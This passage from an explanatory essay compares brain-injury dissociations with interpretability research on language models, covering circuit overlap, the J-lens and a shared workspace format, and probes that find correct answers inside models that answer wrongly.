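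Déjérine's patient had "pure alexia", a loss of reading that leaves writing intact. It often results from a combination of two injuries. One destroys the left visual cortex, and the other cuts the fibers that carry signals from the right visual cortex to the language areas on the left. The patient still sees the letters but can't read them, because the signals don't reach the language areas.

One patient may understand writing but not speech, while another understands speech but not writing. This pattern, called a double dissociation, could mean that people have separate systems for understanding speech and writing. On the disconnection account, both patients have the same working language system, but speech no longer reaches it in the first patient and writing no longer reaches it in the second.

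The main reason to believe that account is that the knowledge is still available by another route. We can look for the same sign in a language model by checking whether it fails a question in one form but answers it correctly in another. Zhang's decimal example fits this pattern, since Claude compared 9.9 and 9.11 incorrectly when asked directly but correctly while explaining the method.

Geschwind's student Marsel Mesulam thought Geschwind had taken the idea too far. Geschwind tried to explain most such disorders in people, including the inability to recognize faces, as breaks between some part of the brain and the language areas. Mesulam argued that failures of recognition are disorders in their own right. A patient who can't name a friend from a photograph may know who it is but be unable to reach the name, or may not recognize the face at all. Similarly, when a model can't report something,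 the information may be disconnected from its answer, or the model may never have had it.

### A part known to be missing

Failures are easier to interpret when researchers already know what a system lacks. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) used such a system to study how people name pictures. According to a leading theory, people first choose a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. Calling a cat a "dog" would be an error at the first step, and calling it a "mat" would be an error at the second. But the errors that define the two steps are also the main evidence for them, and the classic computer models had both steps built in.

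Yang and colleagues used LLaVA 1.6, a model with 13 billion weights that takes in images and produces text. When it names a picture, words with related meanings compete, but it has no step that assembles speech sounds. The researchers predicted that a damaged LLaVA would make errors of meaning on the same pictures as patients do, but errors of sound on different pictures.

The researchers damaged one layer of the model at a time by adding random noise to its weights. They varied the layer, the share of units affected and the amount of noise, and repeated everything with 50 sets of random numbers, for a total of about 37 million naming attempts. They compared the model's answers with those of 88 people with aphasia after a stroke, who had named the same 175 pictures over 1,007 sessions. For each type of response, they ranked the pictures by how often patients gave it and by how often the model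 gave it, then correlated the two rankings.

| Response to a picture of a cat | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ("cat") | match | 0.50 |
| Related in meaning ("dog") | match | 0.32 |
| Related in meaning and sound ("rat") | match | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word ("chair") | match | 0.44 |
| Nonword that sounds similar ("cag") | left open | 0.35 |
| No response | left open | 0.42 |
| Real word that sounds similar ("mat") | no match | 0.11 |
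| Nonword that sounds different ("blosh") | no match | 0.08 |

All six firm predictions came true. Correct answers and five types of error matched, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The last two rows showed no significant relation. This is some evidence that people do have two steps. Which pictures lead patients to say a similar-sounding word seems to depend on something that the model lacks.

However, the predictions were less risky than they look. The same group had already found that the damaged model produced similar-sounding words less often than patients do. Similar-sounding nonwords are also errors of sound on the standard theory, yet they matched. Yang and colleagues suggest that words with weakly represented meanings cause these nonwords, but a mismatch would have fit the two-step theory just as well. The rows also differ less clearly than their labels suggest, because the 95% confidence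 interval for "mat" errors (−0.04 to 0.26) overlaps with the one for "dog" errors (0.17 to 0.46).

A more serious problem is that the pattern disappeared when the researchers ran the same model through different software. Only one or two types of response then matched. No one has explained why, so the result may depend on details of the software as well as on what the model lacks.

We learn very little from this study about whether models understand anything. Yang and colleagues used a known fact about a model to learn about people, and we can't reverse the inference to learn about models. Random noise caused the errors, so they are poor evidence of why undamaged models fail. A model can also have trouble with the same pictures as patients without knowing what a stethoscope is for. We also have to describe the missing part carefully, because although LLaVA does not assemble speech sounds,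 a model can learn something about sound from text, as GPT-4o must have done to judge whether two words rhyme.

### The repair test

Yang and colleagues suggest testing their explanation by adding a component trained on speech. If they are right, the model's similar-sounding errors should then occur on the same pictures as patients' errors. That repair would supply what they think is missing, whereas testing whether an ability is already there requires a repair that supplies as little as possible. If a repair that adds no information about the answer removes the failure, the ability was present.

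A doctor does something similar by writing down a sentence that a patient can't understand when it is spoken. Writing it down adds no information, so if the patient then understands it, the understanding has to come from the patient.

We can check whether a fix adds information by asking whether someone who saw only the fix could guess the answer better. "Work through the steps before you reply" is the same whether the question is about Hungary, Peru or Japan, so it gives no clue about which river to name, while "The capital of Hungary is Budapest" does.

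If the model passes, it could do the task without further training, though not necessarily under the original conditions, because it may still need written steps to combine two facts. If the model still fails, we learn much less, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong fix.

A researcher who chooses the fix after seeing the answers can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose a model guesses at random on 20 yes-or-no questions, and the researcher tries 50 wordings of the instructions. Even if no wording helps, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will produce 15 or more right answers, so the fix must also work on new questions.

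The same problem arose in practice when Yang and colleagues studied smaller models. They searched many combinations of layer, noise and extent of damage for the one that best matched the patients. For a version of LLaVA with 7 billion weights, the best correlation for correct answers was 0.21. That would be significant if they had tested only one combination, but it means much less after a search through as many as 3,200.

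A fix can also mislead by supplying the ability being tested. If a model multiplies correctly only with a calculator, its answers show that it can use a calculator, not that it can multiply. Instructions can cause the same problem less obviously. "First name the capital, then name the river that runs through it" mentions no particular river, but it supplies a plan, which may be what the model lacked.

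A similar difficulty arises with patients. Davies notes that people with brain injuries sometimes regain normal scores by using the parts that still work to do a task in a new way. A normal score therefore does not show that the damaged part has recovered. With a model, a researcher can remove the plan from the instruction and ask the model only to write out its working. If it still answers "the Danube", it came up with the plan itself. If it succeeds only with the full instruction, the test has shown that it can find capitals and rivers and follow a plan, but not that it can work out on its own how to combine those steps.

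## Whether language models contain separable parts

Researchers can look for the parts of an open language model directly instead of inferring them from its failures. They can use this approach to test Mahowald and colleagues' idea that specialized parts might form during training. The brain's language network responds to both grammar and word meanings. If training has produced something similar in a model, different grammatical tasks should mostly use the same components, while tasks that need facts or reasoning should use different ones.

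### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues tested this in five open models with 2 to 8 billion weights: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Mistral and OLMo. All were base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They used five formal tasks and five functional ones.

| Task | Kind | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | formal | The keys on the cabinet | are |
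| Pronoun agreement | formal | Maria said that | she |
| "Never" and "ever" | formal | The customer that the managers liked has | never |
| Word categories | formal | Roses are a type of | flower |
| Plurals of invented words | formal | There was one trult. Now there are two | trults |
| Who receives what | functional | Alice and Bob went out. Alice gave water to | Bob |
| Objects in boxes | functional | The apple is in Box F. Box F contains the | apple |
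| Colored objects | functional | I see an orange textbook and a red puzzle. The textbook is | orange |
| Later years | functional | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | 43 or above |
| Capitals | functional | France, whose capital, | Paris |

The study left out social reasoning because models of the size it examined are generally poor at it, and circuit methods work best on tasks that a model can do. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how models organize the abilities they have than about abilities they may lack.

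For each task, the researchers used 500 examples, each paired with a contrasting one, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet". They estimated how much the model's preference would change if a single connection carried its value from the contrasting example, and ranked all the connections by the size of this effect. The circuit was the shortest list from the top of the ranking that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured recovery as follows:

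faithfulness = (*c* − *z*) ÷ (*m* − *z*)

Here *m* is the whole model's score, *z* is its score when every connection carries contrasting values, and *c* is its score when only the circuit keeps its normal values. For verb agreement, the score is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. In an invented example, the model's score after "The keys on the cabinet" is 0.60 normally, −0.60 with the values on every connection replaced, and 0.45 with only the circuit's values kept. The circuit's faithfulness is (0.45 + 0.60) ÷ (0.60 + 0.60), or 0.875, so it passes.

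Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of 1,000 connections each that share 200 contain 1,800 different connections, so their overlap is 200 ÷ 1,800, or 0.11. The median overlap across all pairs of tasks was also 0.11. It was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, and 0.11 both for pairs of functional tasks and for pairs with one of each.

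These figures are evidence against a single grammar network. An overlap of 0.15 means that two circuits of equal size share only about a quarter of their connections. But nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance, so the circuits are not completely separate. If each circuit took a random 2% of a model's connections, the expected overlap would be about 0.01.

The tasks that overlapped most were about similar subjects. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and the three tasks about where people or objects are had an average overlap of 0.27. When the researchers grouped tasks by their patterns of overlap, they put choosing a later year with three of the grammatical tasks, and naming the category of a rose with the tasks about people and objects.

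Overlap can't be high when one circuit is much larger than the other. On average, the circuit for verb agreement used 0.71% of a model's connections, and the circuit for colored objects used 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.24. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how much of one circuit lay inside another, and found that functional circuits did not generally contain formal ones. Circuits for bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" and for repeating a random token had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for the formal tasks, so the use of words in the functional tasks does not fully explain the overlap.

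The parts that the circuits shared were mostly MLPs, the feed-forward blocks. Every circuit included every MLP in its model, and most of the shared connections ran from one MLP to another, through the whole depth of the model. Removing this shared backbone cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Damage to the backbone would probably harm all ten tasks, so a researcher who had tested only grammar could mistake the backbone for a part specific to grammar.

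### Why two measures disagree

The results look different when one task's circuit is tested on another task. A grammatical circuit recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on another grammatical task, and a functional circuit recovered 14% on another functional task. When circuits were tested on tasks of the other kind, the medians were 1% and 5%. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all five grammatical tasks together, separate from all the functional ones. The division was even clearer when the researchers rebuilt the circuits from whole heads and MLPs, or from single neurons (the individual numbers in a model's internal states).

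The two measures disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Suppose two circuits of 1,000 connections share 200. The first circuit will perform the second task fairly well if those 200 account for most of the performance on that task, but it will fail if they make only small adjustments. The overlap is 0.11 in both cases. Hanna and colleagues consider a circuit's ability to do another task a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most.

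That seems right, but the scores are very low. A typical grammatical circuit loses 89% of the model's performance when tested on a different grammatical task, which is hard to reconcile with a general-purpose grammar module. A circuit can also score well on another task because it happens to leave out components that work against the right answer. So the circuits' performance gives some evidence of a division between the two kinds of task, but there is little evidence that grammar has a separate place in the model.

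### The dispute over a "language network"

AlKhamissi and colleagues had reached a more definite conclusion in 2024, that they had found a language network in the models they tested. According to Hanna and colleagues, AlKhamissi's team showed the models sentences and lists of non-words, a contrast neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain. They then selected the neurons that responded most differently to the two. These neurons predicted brain activity better than randomly chosen neurons did, and setting them to zero harmed the models' performance.

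Hanna and colleagues object that a few neurons in these models, called outliers, have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. If an ordinary neuron usually has the value 10 and an outlier has the value 200, a 5% change in the outlier is as large as a doubling of the ordinary neuron's value. A search for big differences will therefore tend to find outliers whether or not they have anything to do with language. Models also depend on outliers for almost everything, and storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Setting them to zero might therefore damage language only because it damages the model's abilities in general.

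This is a plausible alternative explanation, but Hanna and colleagues did not report checking how many of the selected neurons were outliers. The objection is strong if the neurons were chosen by the raw size of the difference, but much weaker if they were chosen by a statistical test that compares the difference with each neuron's normal variation. It also applies more clearly to the damage from setting the neurons to zero than to the match with brain activity. A better experiment would give the selected neurons their values from another text instead of zero, do the same to outliers that were not selected, and check whether the model can still do arithmetic when its grammar fails.

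The random damage that Yang and colleagues did to LLaVA can't show whether the model has a separate part for language, because noise disturbs everything a layer does.

### States that a model could put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a common format, rather than a common place, in which a model makes information available for many uses. They took the idea from global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. It holds that most mental processing is automatic and specialized, but a small selection of information enters a shared "workspace" where many processes can use it. People can talk about what is in the workspace, so the researchers looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words.

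They began by measuring how a tiny change in an internal state affects the model's final state, at the same position or any later one. The table of all these effects is called a *Jacobian*. For each layer, they averaged the Jacobians from 1,000 passages of text:

*J* = average of (change in a final state ÷ tiny change in the state at this layer)

The average matters because an internal state may lead to a word in one passage by accident. As a simplified example, suppose raising one number in a state by 0.01 raises the model's score for "Danube" by 0.03 in one passage, by nothing in a second and by 0.03 in a third. The ratios of the change in score to the change in the number are 3, 0 and 3, and their average is 2. If the effect occurred in only one passage out of 1,000, the average would be 0.003.

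The new method, the "J-lens", multiplies a state by *J* and then applies the model's own final step. This gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. The logit lens skips the multiplication, which works well in late layers but badly in earlier ones. The J-lens also gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the states that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in a layer's states.

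In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

They then tested whether swapping other information about the same concept would have worked as well. They split the internal representation of each concept into a J-space part, which held only 6–7% of its variation, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder. The researchers had chosen the J-space directions for their effect on words, so an effect on the next word alone would be unsurprising. However, the same directions also carry unspoken steps in two-step questions, which the definition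 does not guarantee.

### The same information by two routes

If the J-space is a shared format for flexible use, only some of the tasks that rely on the same fact should need it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they measured how strongly the model's internal states pointed in the "Spanish" and "French" directions, then swapped the two values and left the rest of each state unchanged.

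| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, after a French sentence is added | Yes | Yes |

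Across eight passages, the answers to the first four tasks switched almost every time, while those to the last two hardly changed. The J-lens detected the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks, so the continuation evidently did not depend on it.

The researchers made the exchange only at the words of the question, so the model's internal states for the passage stayed normal. The model could therefore have continued in Spanish by following the Spanish words in front of it. This supports the claim that continuation takes a different route, but it doesn't show that the model represented the passage as French and continued in Spanish anyway.

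The other test was about line length. Models can continue a passage with line breaks at a regular width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters in a line. When Sonnet 4.5 did this, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". Exchanging the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the model replied "F" for "forty-six", or "S" after the exchange. The results were similar across 11 passages.

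Exchanging the number directions had no effect on where the model broke its lines, but this is weak evidence because those directions may have been nearly inactive during that task, in which case exchanging them would have changed almost nothing. The stronger evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly with no numbers in the J-lens, and that numbers appeared there as soon as a question required them. A model can therefore use information for one task and still need a prompt to make it available for others.

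The result was similar for grammatical tense. When the model predicted the next word of a passage about the past, it used the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the J-lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. A person who speaks correctly may likewise have to stop and think before naming the tense. This also fits Zhang's finding that the ability to do something and the ability to explain it can be separate.

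### Switching off the shared format

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position, they removed the ten most active word directions from the internal state, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. They made this exception to disrupt silent reasoning without simply blocking the answer. They used light, medium and heavy suppression, which differed in the range of layers affected.

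The model normally answers two-step questions almost perfectly. Suppression sharply reduced its accuracy on them, and heavy suppression brought it close to zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less at most positions. The researchers then tried 14 tasks and compared the results with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model they left intact.

| Effect of suppression | Tasks |
|---|---|
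| Almost none, even at the heavy strength | multiple-choice exam questions; picking the odd one out; finding an answer in a given passage; classifying the sentiment of a text; judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Falls well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | trivia without options; two-step questions; completing analogies; summarizing; translating; decoding a simple cipher; writing sonnets |
| Much smaller loss when the model writes out its steps | school mathematics with written working, compared with the same problems answered directly |

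The model keeps some abilities and loses others within both formal and functional competence. It can still judge grammar but can no longer translate or write sonnets, which also require command of a language. It can still answer exam questions but not trivia questions, although both require knowledge of the world. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still classify a text, compare options and pick out an answer, but can no longer build a picture of the context and use it flexibly.

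A simpler explanation is that the tasks on which performance fell mostly require free-form answers. A model answering a multiple-choice question only has to choose among options, whereas errors can build up as it writes a sonnet. The suppression spared only words that were likely to come next, so it may also have removed words the model was planning to use later. But the mathematics results suggest that length alone isn't the cause. Suppression did less harm when the model wrote out the steps, even though this made its answers much longer. This makes sense if the model no longer has to keep a result in the J-space once it has written it down.

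The difference is also only a single dissociation, so the impaired tasks might need more of some general capacity. Ruling this out would require finding damage that leaves performance on two-step questions intact but impairs, for example, judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable.

The argument also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" tasks could be defined as those that do not need the J-space. The claim that models can still do automatic tasks without the J-space would then be true by definition. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a given task will need it. A rule that could predict this would make the theory much easier to test.

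### Outside assessments

Anthropic invited several scientists to respond to the paper and published their replies together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues mostly find the main result convincing but disagree about how much it shows.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, call the finding a landmark but point out that the J-space is "not a dedicated population of units". Their theory predicts that the brain's workspace has its own cells, with long fibers that connect distant areas. In a language model, the word directions use the same neurons as everything else, so nobody could remove the J-space by cutting out a group of neurons.

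They also proposed tests based on experiments with people. In one, the model reads a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and has to name either the country the passage suggests or a different one. Dehaene and Naccache report that removing the "France" direction from early layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing the direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

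This comes closer to a double dissociation, because early damage impairs avoiding the word but spares naming it, while late damage impairs naming and, if anything, helps with avoiding. The late result is unsurprising, since removing a word's direction just before the answer should make the word less likely. The early result is more informative because it suggests that the model has to represent "France" internally to avoid saying it.

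Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish a *set* of widely available states from a unified *stream* of them. In a set, some states might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little connecting the two. Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for a set is strong but the evidence for a stream is inconclusive. They add that the J-lens probably picks out states with large effects, so it is not very surprising that those states influence many later steps. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they found no clear modules for a workspace to connect.

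Neel Nanda, who leads research on the insides of language models at Google DeepMind, gives the most technical response. He accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results but regards the J-lens as only a rough way to read it. The J-lens has no direction, for instance, for a concept that takes several tokens to write. Nanda also warns about experiments in which the model writes freely after an intervention. Removing the direction for a word may just stop the model from writing that word, which may then change everything it writes afterwards. Nanda raised this concern about another of the paper's experiments, but it also applies to the summaries and sonnets.

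Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the work using Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer. Swapping directions had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Tests involving several languages and misspelled words gave similar results to the original work, but those involving poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable. The replications Nanda describes don't include the passage-language swap, the line-length test or the suppression of the whole J-space, so they support the idea of a shared format more than the claim about which tasks depend on it.

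The replication also found that single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the J-lens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, which was a new result. One of these sentences was the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". Qwen normally recognized the pun, but when the researchers pushed its internal states away from these phrases, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. If this result holds up, the phrases may indicate that the model is working out how to read a sentence. But merely removing them had little effect, and pushing a model's states too hard can confuse it for unrelated reasons.

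### Places, formats and functions

Some places in a language model are specialized. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space carries interpretable content only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the last ones. Within that range, Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads that best carried J-space content from one position to another. When they planted a concept in the model's internal states while it read the user's message, the model reported the concept in up to 54% of trials. Switching off those heads lowered the figure to 9%, but switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it.

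This is a clear case of a disconnected component, because the researchers had put the concept there and knew it was present. The rest of the model kept working almost normally, and its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The result shows that a particular disconnection can stop a model from reporting something without making it less fluent, but not that such disconnections cause the mistakes of undamaged models.

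A shared format is a different sort of part, which we can recognize by how many uses one representation has. If "France" has such a representation, replacing it with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent together. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 cases, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and numbers worst. This is good evidence of a shared format for some concepts, but the many failures mean either that the format is patchy or that the J-lens often misses it.

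For grammar, the evidence is strongest for parts in a third sense, as functions. The circuits for two grammatical tasks have mostly different connections, but each performs the other's task slightly better than a circuit for facts or reasoning would. A researcher looking for a single grammar region in these models would probably not find one, but the models could still have specialized machinery for grammar.

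A claim that a model lacks a part should therefore specify which sense of "part" it means. In the Hungarian example, the model may store the link between Budapest and the Danube in a form that helps it continue a sentence about Budapest, but never bring "Budapest" into the shared format when asked only about "the capital of Hungary". In that case, no place in the model would be missing or damaged. Asking for the capital first might bring the name into use, just as asking about line length brought out a number that had already been guiding the model's line breaks.

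## Whether the right answer is inside the model when it answers wrongly

When a model wrongly answers "Tisza", its internal states may still contain the right answer, "Danube". Researchers check for this by training probes on the states that produce wrong answers. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes an apparently perfect case of disconnection.

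### Ten apples

Venkatesh gave Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion weights, a list with the word "apple" repeated ten times and asked how many times the word appeared. The model answered 8. It also answered 8 for lists of 9, 11, 12 and 15 apples.

Yet from the first layer onward, a probe could predict the number of apples from the model's state at the end of the prompt, accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Venkatesh then used the logit lens to track which number ranked highest through the model's 16 layers. It was 12 before and after layer 14's attention, and 8 after that layer's MLP. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and that this MLP overwrites it.

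The probe may have detected the length of the list rather than a count. Venkatesh trained and tested it on 13 lists, each made up of 3 to 15 copies of one word, so the count always equaled the length. A probe that detected only length would have scored just as well. Length is probably easy for a transformer to pick up, which might be why a single layer was enough.

A list of nine apples and one banana would separate the two, because its length is 10 and the right count is 9. Venkatesh asked the models about such a list but did not use it to test the probe. Qwen2.5 3B, which counts ten apples correctly, answered 10. (It doesn't always report the length, since it answered 0 when every word was "banana".)

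*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for saying that a model encodes an answer. A probe must find the correct answer and switch to the opposite one when a small change to the question reverses the correct answer. Control probes that use irrelevant directions must do no better than chance. For counting apples, a similar test would be to swap one apple for a banana.

The other problem appeared when Venkatesh switched off the MLP. If the MLP had been overwriting a correct count, the model should then have given the right number, but it did not.

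| Apples in the list | Normal answer | Answer with the MLP switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 |

Switching off the MLP corrected none of the wrong answers and made the only right answer wrong. Before the MLP, the leading number was 12 for every list in the table, so the MLP was usually replacing one wrong number with another. The MLP clearly contributes to the answer "8", but the model may never have had the right count in a form it could output.

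The evidence is better for Llama 3.2 3B, which normally answers 14 for ten apples. When Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP with its average from lists of different words, the model gave the right count for 8, 9 and 11 apples, but not for 10, 12 or 15. It also counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. This suggests the model already had the ability to count them, since the punctuation doesn't indicate how many apples there are. But all the lists in that comparison had ten items, so a model that tends to answer "10" when a list contains commas would also have been right. Testing commas in lists of other lengths could rule this out.

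### An answer of "yes" to everything

Venkatesh compared a probe with the model's final answer, but the scores behind an answer may contain information that the answer doesn't show. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, checked the scores before crediting a model with hidden knowledge.

The study used 600 logic problems, built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each problem had a conclusion that followed from the premises and a false one that differed from it by a single edit. The model had to answer YES or NO to whether each conclusion followed. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

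To see whether the model had nevertheless separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones, Villuri and colleagues looked at its margin:

margin = score for YES − score for NO

The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The AUC measures how well the margin ranked the conclusions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion has a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

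The margin had an AUC of 0.887, so it usually favored YES more strongly when the conclusion was valid. The model still answered YES every time because every margin was above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one has a margin of 2. The model answers YES to both. Subtracting 3 from each margin gives 1 and −1, which makes both answers right.

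Villuri and colleagues made this correction with a single number, about 2.93. They fitted it on 29 of the logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. They got the same result by setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

A probe on the model's internal states did even better, with an AUC of 0.964, but most of what it detected was already in the model's own scores. Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to choose among three diagnoses for models whose answers are no better than chance.

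| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ranking, wrong threshold | high | high | moving the threshold |
| The readout misses the information | near 0.5 | high | using the internal states directly |
| Nothing found | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | nothing, according to Villuri and colleagues |

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of why the margin matters. A model always gives option A a score of 0. It gives option B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model therefore always chooses A, and a probe can find the right answer every time the model is wrong. But B's score also shows which option is right, so the probe's success is not evidence of knowledge hidden from the model's scores.

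The same caution applies to *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026). On questions a model had answered wrongly, a probe on the last layer found the correct value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The information was evidently present, but this comparison doesn't show whether it was missing from the model's own scores.

### The maze, and what a probe can pick up by accident

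Villuri and colleagues also tried a task on which they expected a different diagnosis. An ant starts at a fixed point on a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left". The model has to say whether a proposed final position is right. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone could not reveal the answer. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

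| Task for Qwen3 0.6B | Answers | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | all YES | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Maze with 2 or 3 moves | all YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze with 4 to 6 moves | all YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The model behaved identically on all three tasks, so its answers alone could not have revealed that its internal states differed greatly. On the longer paths the probe detected almost nothing, so this failure looks like a missing computation. On the short paths the probe detected something that was largely not reflected in the margin.

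A model may still be able to improve when a probe finds nothing. The probe may have missed something, and a model that can't follow six moves in a single pass may be able to if it writes down each position. On the logic problems, written reasoning raised the small model's accuracy to 90.2%, well above what moving the threshold achieved.

Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to only 81.4%, about the same as the single-number correction and for much the same reason. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly on it, but the AUC hardly changed (0.880 without examples, 0.893 with them). The examples mostly made the model answer NO more often and did little to improve its logic.

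It is also unclear how much the original ranking depended on logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. The probe must have relied on the wording, because without premises there is no way to judge whether a conclusion follows. In 527 of the 600 problems, the false conclusion turned a positive statement negative or a negative one positive. Such edits often make a statement sound less plausible, so the model's margin may also reflect plausibility.

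The evidence is better for false conclusions that use the same words with the roles swapped, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". For these, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The model's states must therefore contain information about how the conclusion relates to the premises.

Surface features were even more misleading when the models wrote their own conclusions. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, often predicted which conclusions were correct better than probes did. For a model with 4 billion weights, the text features had an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The probes' apparent success therefore doesn't show that the models contained information about their own mistakes beyond what was visible in the text. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be seen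 without a probe. Automatic grading by keywords added to the problem because it made the grades depend partly on surface features.

### When the order is backwards

A wrong threshold cannot explain every failure. Villuri and colleagues asked the 4-billion-weight model to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With the options in one order, the margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means nearly every invalid conclusion ranked above nearly every valid one. The model had separated the two groups almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them. Subtracting the same number from every margin cannot fix this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

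In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found backwards rankings when the answers were ordinary words. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion weights judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock tested each model before and after *post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Laubrock reports sensitivity as *d*′, a measure that psychologists use to separate how well someone distinguishes two things from which answer they favor. Here it is another way of writing the AUC:

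*d*′ = √2 × *z*(AUC)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A *d*′ of 0 is chance, and a negative *d*′ means the model tends to rank the texts in the wrong order. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a *d*′ of −1.01 on newspaper passages, equivalent to an AUC of 0.24. In about three pairs out of four, it scored the human's text as more likely to be AI-written than the AI's text. Many of the models also gave the same answer to nearly every text, so their thresholds were wrong too. But moving the threshold to the middle would have made a model with a negative *d*′ less accurate than guessing.

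The next table converts some of Laubrock's results to AUC. The models had to judge whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true or false.

| Judgment | Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship of newspaper passages | Qwen3 8B | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Authorship of textbook summaries | Gemma 3 12B | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Authorship of chat messages | OLMo 2 7B | 0.48 | 0.58 |
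| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Truth of negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Post-training made authorship judgments worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 in *d*′ on average. But models that had misjudged negated statements judged them correctly after post-training. Laubrock searched the conversations used in the first stage of OLMo 2's and Apertus's post-training and found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge authorship. That fits the results, although a search for phrases can miss requests worded differently.

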